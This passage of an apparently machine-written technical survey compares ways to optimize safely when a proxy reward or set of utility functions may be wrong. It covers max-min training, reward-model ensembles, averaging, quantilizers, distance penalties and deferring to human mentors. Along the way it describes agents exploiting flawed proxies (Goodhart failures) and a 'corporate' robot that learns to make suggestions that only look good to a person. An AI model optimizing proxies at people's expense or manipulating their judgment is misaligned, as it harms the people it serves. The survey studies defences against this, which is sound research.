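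| Tomatoes, true reward | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Tomatoes, worst case | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model, true reward | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |
| Language model, worst case | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min has the best worst-case score of the trained agents in every environment except the tomato grid. In the tomato grid, max-min spends less time in unvisited situations than ORPO with the better network, but counting those situations would put max-min ahead only if their reward could be below about −13,500 standard deviations. On the true reward, the original ORPO beats max-min in three of the five environments. But its designers chose the strength of its penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

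Every worst-case score in the table is negative except the reference policy's. An exact maximin agent could never score below zero, because it could always copy the reference policy. So training did not reach the solution that the theory describes, even in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, where it started from the reference policy. Max-min still raised the true reward in all five environments, but its worst-case scores only limit the possible loss and don't guarantee any gain.

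### When the true reward uses other features

The linear version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with nonnegative weights. This makes the set much smaller and excludes many implausible rewards. But the designers can now forget a feature, as the designers of the water system did.

Liu and colleagues tested this in two environments. In the pandemic environment, the proxy covers infections, the strictness of the rules and sudden changes to them, while the true reward also covers political cost. In the traffic environment, the true reward uses journey time instead of the proxy's speed. The table first gives the lowest score over all suitably correlated weighted sums of the proxy's features, then the lowest score over those of the true reward's features.

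| Environment | Method | Proxy's features | True reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic | Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic | Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic | Max-min | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic | Linear max-min | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The linear version beats the reference policy under every reward in the set when evaluated with the features it trained on, but it loses that guarantee in both environments when evaluated with the true reward's features. It then falls behind plain max-min in the traffic environment but stays ahead in the pandemic one. The worst reward for its pandemic policy puts a weight of 0.97 on political cost, far more than on any other feature, although no reward in the training set included political cost.

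Dropping a feature doesn't affect plain max-min, because its set doesn't depend on a list of features. The set contains every reward with the right correlation, including those that count political cost. But it is so broad that the trained agents couldn't get a positive score. Dropping political cost did less harm than dropping filters did in the water example. The linear version's guarantee failed, but it still had the best pandemic result of all under the true reward, which gives political cost a large weight.

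Liu and colleagues suggest that designers could use the worst-case weights to find weak points in a proxy, but the weights in the traffic task are hard to interpret. In the evaluation of the linear agent, the worst-case reward had a weight of 0.76 on the distance between cars and only 0.07 on acceleration. During training, acceleration usually had the largest weight, and the weight on distance fell almost to zero. The two sets of weights may use different scales, because the training method transforms the features first. A designer would have to find out what units the weights are in before drawing any conclusion from them.

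### Nobody knows r

A developer can't calculate the correlation r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents with r from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and say they kept the value with the best worst-case score. They used 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin and 0.4 for the other two environments, including the tomato grid. In the tomato grid, however, r = 0.2 had a better worst-case score than 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37), though 0.4 gave the highest true reward and the least time in unvisited situations.

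Choosing r in this way favours optimistic assumptions, because V rises with r for any policy with a positive average proxy reward. In the example with four answers, always giving the fourth scores −0.05 if r is 0.8 and 0.28 if r is 0.9, even though there is no new information about the answers. The same formula shows that underestimating the correlation is safer than overestimating it. If the true correlation is higher than the designer assumed, the agent still gets at least V, as long as its average proxy reward is positive, but the guarantee can fail if the true correlation is lower.

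Liu and colleagues propose a better way to set r when the developer can obtain the true reward for some of the reference policy's actions. The developer would calculate the correlation in that sample and use the lower end of its confidence interval as r.

A low r was not the safest choice in the experiments, although by this reasoning it should have been. Liu and colleagues report the true reward for all nine values of r in four environments, or 36 settings in total. Max-min finished below the reference policy in 23 of them, including all four environments at r = 0.1. In the traffic environment, it beat the reference policy only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. ORPO finished below the reference policy in 21 of the 36 settings with matching penalties, although those penalties covered only a narrow range.

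An exact solution with r = 0.1 can't do worse than the reference policy under any reward whose correlation is 0.1 or higher. Either the true correlations were below 0.1 or training fell far short of the exact solution, and the negative worst-case scores suggest the latter. Developers who use such methods therefore need to check the trained agent as well as the set of rewards.

### Reward models that share their mistakes

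For language models, the set of rewards is usually an ensemble of reward models. Coste and colleagues tested such ensembles in 2023. *Helping or Herding?* tested them the same year and found that their members shared errors.

Later work helps explain this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, found that standard training does not reliably separate what people like about an answer to a particular question from general features such as length and format. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the same weakness and traces it to the usual training objectives. *Sail into the Headwind* proves that many methods of training on recorded preferences are also vulnerable to chance patterns in the data, which can make poor answers look good and decent ones look bad. Changing the random seed changes neither the objective nor the data, so models trained on the same comparisons are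 likely to share many of these errors.

For their language-model test, Liu, Sun and Zheng trained an ensemble of five reward models from the same small model with different seeds and averaged their rewards. The ensemble achieved the highest proxy reward of any method but raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12. Max-min reached 16.32 and ORPO reached 16.51. The test doesn't show how well using the lowest of the five rewards would have worked.

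Maximin training also did worse than standard training in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, whose set contained slightly changed versions of one learned reward. In both studies, protecting a language model against the worst reward in the set somewhat lowered its score on the measure used to stand in for true quality.

### Groups and objectives

The rewards in a set can also belong to different people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward can't represent people with diverse preferences, and that learning a separate reward for each group isn't enough, since everyone still gets the same language model. It therefore trains the model to maximize the reward of the worst-off group, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The motive is the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which is to maximize the lowest utility of any individual in a society.

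Here the designers risk leaving out a group rather than the one true reward. Maximin doesn't weight groups by size, which is an advantage if the aim is to protect minorities. But the groups' reward models need a common scale. Otherwise, the training will treat a group as the worst off just because its model gives lower numbers to everything.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies maximin to objectives such as helpfulness, safety and truthfulness while a model generates text, without retraining it. At each step, the model generates several candidates for the next passage. A separate network for each objective predicts the reward that the finished answer would earn if it continued from each candidate. The method then finds the weights on the objectives that make the best achievable result as low as possible, and picks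 the candidate with the highest weighted score. These weights define the least-favourable utility for that step, so they can change from one passage to the next.

Son and colleagues tested the method on several standard datasets with up to ten objectives. It achieved higher worst-case rewards than other methods, as it was designed to, and its answers also won more often when a language model judged them.

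How much one objective dominates depends partly on λ, a number that sets how far the method may move from the original model. Son and colleagues report that a low λ spreads the weight across objectives and a high λ puts most of it on one. The exact solution can do the opposite. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either of two passages. One scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other scores 0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Below a λ of about 1.4, safety gets all the weight, because the solution stays close to the original model, which averages 0.25 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. At λ = 10, the weight is more evenly spread, with 29 per cent on helpfulness. The practical algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which are smaller when λ is low, and this may explain the reported pattern.

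A useless objective can receive all the weight in worst-case training. If the designers add a faulty detector that scores both passages 0, all the weight goes to the detector, because nothing the model writes can raise its score. The two passages then tie, and the method can't favor the more helpful or the safer one. Measuring each objective from the original model's average doesn't solve the problem, because the detector's score still never rises. A very noisy group can dominate worst-case training in a similar way.

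## Which changes make the choice depend less on the edge?

Minimax regret would solve the problem of the faulty detector, because every option has zero regret under a function that scores all options the same. A budget set helps by limiting how many weights can take their worst values at once. Several other changes also reduce the influence of extreme members. Each requires something that plain maximin doesn't, and most help only if the true utility function is already in the set.

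### Questions that cut the set where it is longest

The most direct remedy is to learn more, so that fewer functions remain in the set. Zhang and colleagues use the shape of the set to choose each question. Suppose they describe an investor's utility curve by its values at $0, $20, $50 and $100. The curve's rises between these points, v1, v2 and v3, can't be negative and add up to 1, so the possible curves form a triangle.

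1. Find the set's analytic centre, the point with the largest product of distances to the sides. In the triangle, this is the curve whose rises are all 1/3.
2. Fit an ellipsoid inside the set around this centre and extend its longest axis to the edge. The two ends are the curves with rises (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (0, 2/3, 1/3).
3. Find a sure amount that does well under one of these curves and a gamble that does well under the other, so that the central curve values both equally. One such pair is a sure $18 and a 45 per cent chance of $50, which both score 0.3 under the central curve.
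4. Of all such pairs, offer the investor the one whose answer cuts the axis most nearly at a right angle, and discard the curves that disagree with her choice. If curves are straight between the listed amounts, she prefers the $18 exactly when v1 is larger than v2, so either answer removes half the triangle.
5. Add $18 to the listed amounts and repeat.

The last step matters because real curves bend between the listed amounts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the true first two rises are 0.18 and 0.81, but the person prefers the sure amount because it is worth much more to her than a straight line implies. Given that answer, a method with a fixed list of amounts requires the first rise to be at least as large as the second, which rules out the true curve even though she answered correctly.

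The table shows how the method did with a simulated person whose curve was S-shaped.

| Questions asked | Largest error of the central curve | Widest range of possible utilities at any amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

The central curve is close to the truth after 50 questions, but the set is still wide, and maximin depends on its width. Zhang and colleagues blame "certain extreme vertices" and add a second kind of question to remove them. Suppose the utility of $50 is the least certain, ranging from 0.2 to 0.9, and the central curve puts it at 0.6. The interviewer offers a choice between a sure $50 and a 60 per cent chance of $100. Either answer eliminates every value on one side of 0.6.

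Armbruster and Delage's partly random questions also shrink the set well, but only if the analyst knows the curve's general shape or how steep it can be. The newer method requires neither. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on several years of market data, together with their scheme for narrowing the set around its centre. After 50 questions, the amount of narrowing made little difference to investors with S-shaped curves. For an investor with a concave curve, narrowing the set brought results noticeably closer to those she would have had if the analyst had known her true curve.

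The method assumes that people never answer wrongly. One wrong answer can remove the true curve, and later questions can't restore it. Questions about money also can't reveal a value that nobody thought to ask about.

### Mixing the worst case with an average

In terms of utility, the compromise that Kuester and Wieland recommend scores an option by

B(x) = (1 − t)·m(x) + t·V(x),

where m is a weighted average of the members and t is the weight on the worst case. B(x) is also the lowest score that x gets under any function of the form (1 − t)m + tu, with u in the value set. Blending is therefore maximin on a smaller set, in which every member has moved part of the way towards the average. The edge still determines the score, but it is closer to the middle. With t = 0.5, the agent gives up at most one unit of guaranteed value for each unit of average value that it gains.

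In Kuester and Wieland's example, a central bank is almost certain of a model that had no weight under the minimax policy, and it sets t to 0.5. The implied prior then puts half its weight on the bank's preferred model and between 0.476 and 0.500 on the model that dominated before. The policy hardly changes, because the dominant model's losses are so large that half the weight is probably enough to determine most of it. In the preferred model, the shortfall falls from 0.10–0.15 percentage points of inflation to 0.07–0.11. In the Area-Wide Model it can still reach 0.78 points, compared with at most 0.32 under equal weights on all four models.

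Blending breaks the tie that the faulty detector caused, because both passages have a worst score of zero and the average then determines the choice. But it can't always separate a bad member from good ones. In the earlier example with 12 units and a fourth, worthless project, suppose m averages only the three real projects. If t is above 1/4, the agent still gives each of the four projects 3 units. If t is below 1/4, the fourth project gets nothing. The lowest score is then always zero, so every way of dividing the 12 units among the real projects scores the same, and the agent may give them all to one.

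A soft minimum moves more gradually from the average to the worst case. For a list of n functions, one version is

S(x) = −(1/β)·ln(the average of e^(−βu(x)) over the list).

S is close to the minimum score when β is large and close to the average when β is small. Suppose nine functions score an option 7 and a tenth scores it 0. The minimum is 0 and the average is 6.3, while S is 2.3 for β = 1 and 6.0 for β = 0.1. With n functions, S exceeds the minimum by at most ln(n)/β, so one very low score still has a large effect on S when β is large.

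The soft minimum also reduces the effect of a badly chosen unit of utility. With the functions a, b and c/100, maximin gave the third project 11.76 of the 12 units. A soft minimum with β = 1 gives it 2.7, and one with β = 10 gives it 10.9. The designer has to choose β, whose effect depends on the units of utility. Unlike the minimum, S also changes when someone lists a function twice or adds a compromise between two others, so the designer has to decide how much each function should count.

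### Can an average do the whole job?

If t is zero, the agent ignores the worst case and maximizes an average of the functions, weighted by how probable each one is. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) argues that this can work well if the functions include everything the designer knows. In its example, there are 1,005 variables that people might care about. The agent knows that people care about five of them and 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to spend on the variables, with diminishing returns, so spending 200 on one raises it to about 14.

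An agent that maximizes the mean of the five known variables spends everything on those five, which is the usual Goodhart failure. If it instead maximizes the expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about, it also spends a little on each uncertain one. If a variable equals the square root of the spending on it, which fits Armstrong's figures, each known variable falls from 14.1 to 8.2 and each uncertain one rises from 0 to 0.8. But this agent still neglects any variable that takes a lot of spending to raise.

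In Armstrong's third version, utility is the lowest value among whichever of the 105 variables people care about. The agent now raises all the variables that are easy to raise equally. Once about 40 of the uncertain variables are hard to raise, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent raises those too. It is then about as cautious as a maximin agent, although it maximizes an ordinary expected value, because the caution comes from the utility functions instead of the decision rule. A defender of averaging can add that any good reason for using a minimum is information that belongs in the utility functions.

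Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) replies that an average of several slightly wrong functions is another slightly wrong function. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but there is no obvious reason why it should never fail. Averaging gives the agent an incentive to hedge, but Demski considers it "fairly weak". The agent will still accept a terrible result under one function in return for a moderate gain under many others.

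Demski's first estimate is that the true function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose every function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. An option that is perfect under all the other functions but worthless under the true one has a weighted average score of 1 − w, while an option that is perfect only under the true function averages w. If w is below one half, the agent may choose the first option. If w is above one half, the chosen option's true score is at least (2w − 1)/w, which is 0.67 when w is 0.75. Demski adds that the danger is usually smaller than this, because plausible functions tend to agree about a lot. However, the true function may be missing from the list, or people may not have one.

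In the comments on Demski's essay, Armstrong replied that the one-half result holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility drops steeply when some key variable is lost, the agent will probably protect that variable. Armstrong also planned to define the correct preferences through a procedure for constructing them, so that a large enough set would contain them by definition. Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help, but preferred to base them on how the agent learns its candidate functions. If those functions all fit the same data, the agent will find it hard to satisfy them without partly satisfying the true one.

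The water system shows what each of them gets right. Suppose the designers think clean water equals min(a, b, c) with probability p and min(a, b) otherwise. With 12 units to spend, an agent that maximizes the average buys no filters if p is below 1/3 and 4 units if p is above 1/3. Maximin buys 4 units whatever p is. Now suppose people value clean water by its logarithm, which makes losing all of it infinitely bad. The averaging agent then buys 12p units of filters for p up to 1/3, so it buys 1.2 units even when p is only 10 per cent.

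Demski's worry is therefore justified for linear functions, and Armstrong's steep losses fix the problem. But the designers have to know which losses are steep, and averaging doesn't help if they never thought of filters. The example assumes a list of the variables people might care about, and Armstrong acknowledges that making this list is a challenge.

### Optimizing less

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested changing how hard the agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's design, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those people would normally make, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

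A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, for any kind of harm that can't be negative. Suppose the town's engineers would leave out filters in one plan out of 10,000, and those plans have the highest proxy scores. A maximizer always picks one of them, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so only 1 per cent of the time, even if its designers never thought of filters.

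Quantilizing limits how much more likely an action can become than under the base distribution, but this limit is weaker for long sequences of decisions. If the agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.5, some sequences can become 1,024 times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires more computation.

A quantilizer can itself be a maximin rule. Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* sets the amount of optimization according to how reliable the proxy is. Suppose the designer knows only that the gap between the proxy and the true utility averages at most ε over the base distribution. The value set then contains every function that satisfies this limit, including many that nobody has thought of. The worst one puts the whole gap on a plan whose probability has risen the most, so the guarantee is

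(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − ε/q.

Gillen credits Taylor with a proof that a quantilizer is always the best choice in this case. A less reliable proxy (larger ε) justifies less optimization (larger q). For example, if the base plans' proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the guarantee is 10 − 5q − ε/q. With ε = 0.05, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 9. With ε = 0.2, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 8.

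Gillen's own version starts from a distribution over utility functions and a limit on its average error, which the designer estimates on examples kept out of training. The best policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too noisy. Gillen points out that such a limit provides almost no information about situations that never occur in the data. Strong optimization would require very accurate knowledge of values, and developers might be tempted to bypass the restriction.

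*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to perform significantly worse because they restrict planning everywhere, and doesn't expect the protection to justify that loss. *MONA* (2025) notes that it is hard to judge when a result is good enough.

Limited optimization also fails if the proxy overrates something that is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the original behaviour has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, a limited adjustment towards the proxy raises the true reward to 0.60. When the proxy most overrates a common output, the same limit allows the true reward to fall to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87. A quantilizer's limit on harm would still hold here, but that limit is a multiple of the harm from the original behaviour, which was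 already frequent.

### A penalty for distance from the set

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues penalize models outside the set but not its members, so their rule is at least as cautious as maximin. It can therefore help when the true model is missing from the set, but it doesn't discount implausible members.

Extending the rule from probability models to utilities requires further choices. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1, and statisticians have standard measures of the distance between two distributions. Utility functions have no natural unit or lower limit. One possible distance is the average squared difference between two functions over a base distribution of familiar outcomes. If the penalty is λ times this distance, the worst function outside the set lowers each outcome's score in proportion to how much more often the agent brings it about than the base distribution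 does. The penalized worst case is then

V(x) − (1 + χ²)/(4λ),

where χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base distribution, as in the training methods described earlier.

So the idea carries over, but it becomes a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour. A comment on Gillen's essay makes a similar connection for a common reinforcement learning penalty, which is also optimal against a certain set of altered rewards. For the water system, such a penalty would discourage plans without filters because the town has never used such a plan, but it would equally discourage a new kind of pump that worked better.

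A designer can also penalize doubtful members of the set. If the agent adds 3 to the score of the worthless fourth project, it gives that project 0.75 units and each real one 3.75, instead of giving all four 3. If it adds 4, the fourth project gets nothing and the others get 4 each. Unlike blending, this keeps the agent hedging among the real projects, but the designer has to know which function is doubtful. As with the fixed penalty in the water system, the penalty matters less as resources grow. With 120 units and a penalty of 3, the fourth project still gets 27.75.

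### Handing the decision to a person

When the functions in the set disagree, an agent can ask a person which one is right instead of compromising. In the first table of options, the compromise guaranteed 3, and following a signal that was right three times out of four guaranteed 3.75. Asking a person works the same way, except that asking lowers the payoff by some amount. If the answer is right with probability r whichever function is correct, the guarantee is 5r minus that amount. Asking for a perfectly reliable answer is therefore better than compromising if it lowers the payoff by less than 2. If the answer is right less than 60 per cent of the time, compromising is better even when asking doesn't lower the payoff at all.

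Suppose the agent acts alone only when every function in the set rates its plan at least as highly as the status quo. An extreme member can then make the agent ask people first, but it can't decide the outcome. An implausible member wastes people's time, and they may remove it once they notice. But an omitted value causes no disagreement. If the town currently has 4 units of each part, both a and b rate (6, 6, 0) above the status quo, so the agent gives up the filters without asking anyone.

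In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use unfamiliarity as the agent's reason to defer to a trusted mentor. Real rewards run from 0 to 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that −L won't occur in familiar situations, but it can't rule it out in new ones. Whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to the mentor. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects rewards near 1, a 2 per cent chance of a lasting loss is enough to make it defer.

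They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor does. For the water system, this could mean that the agent never drops the filters until a mentor does. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the agent is only as safe as its mentors.

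The mentors also have a lot of work to do. The agent hands control to them at random times to learn from them, less and less often but for longer periods. The share of time they are in control approaches zero, but slowly. If rewards lose 1 per cent of their value with each step of delay, then under the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth.

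How the agent consults people also matters. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares ways for a robot to choose suggestions for a person who can misjudge them. The "corporate" method maximizes the chance that she accepts the suggestion, so the robot may learn to make suggestions that only look good. The "collaborative" method maximizes the true value of whatever she ends up choosing.

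### An unfounded member or a missing value

The table compares what the remedies do about the two ways in which a value set can be wrong.

| Remedy | An unfounded member | A missing true function | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that cut the set | Can remove it | No help | Correct answers |
| Blend or soft minimum | Reduces its influence | No help | Weights, and a value for t or β |
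| Average | Reduces its influence | No help | Probabilities, and functions that show which losses are steep |
| Quantilizer | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | A base distribution that rarely does harm |
| Penalty for distance from the set | No help | Helps if the true function is near the set | A measure of distance |
| Asking when members disagree | Causes needless questions | No help | People who know the answer |
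| Deferring in unfamiliar situations | Blocks new kinds of harm | Blocks new kinds of harm | Safe mentors |

Quantilizers and mentors can protect a value that nobody listed, because people's ordinary behaviour often respects it. The town's engineers buy filters even if none of them would think to include filters in a utility function. Neither remedy helps with a value that people already neglect.
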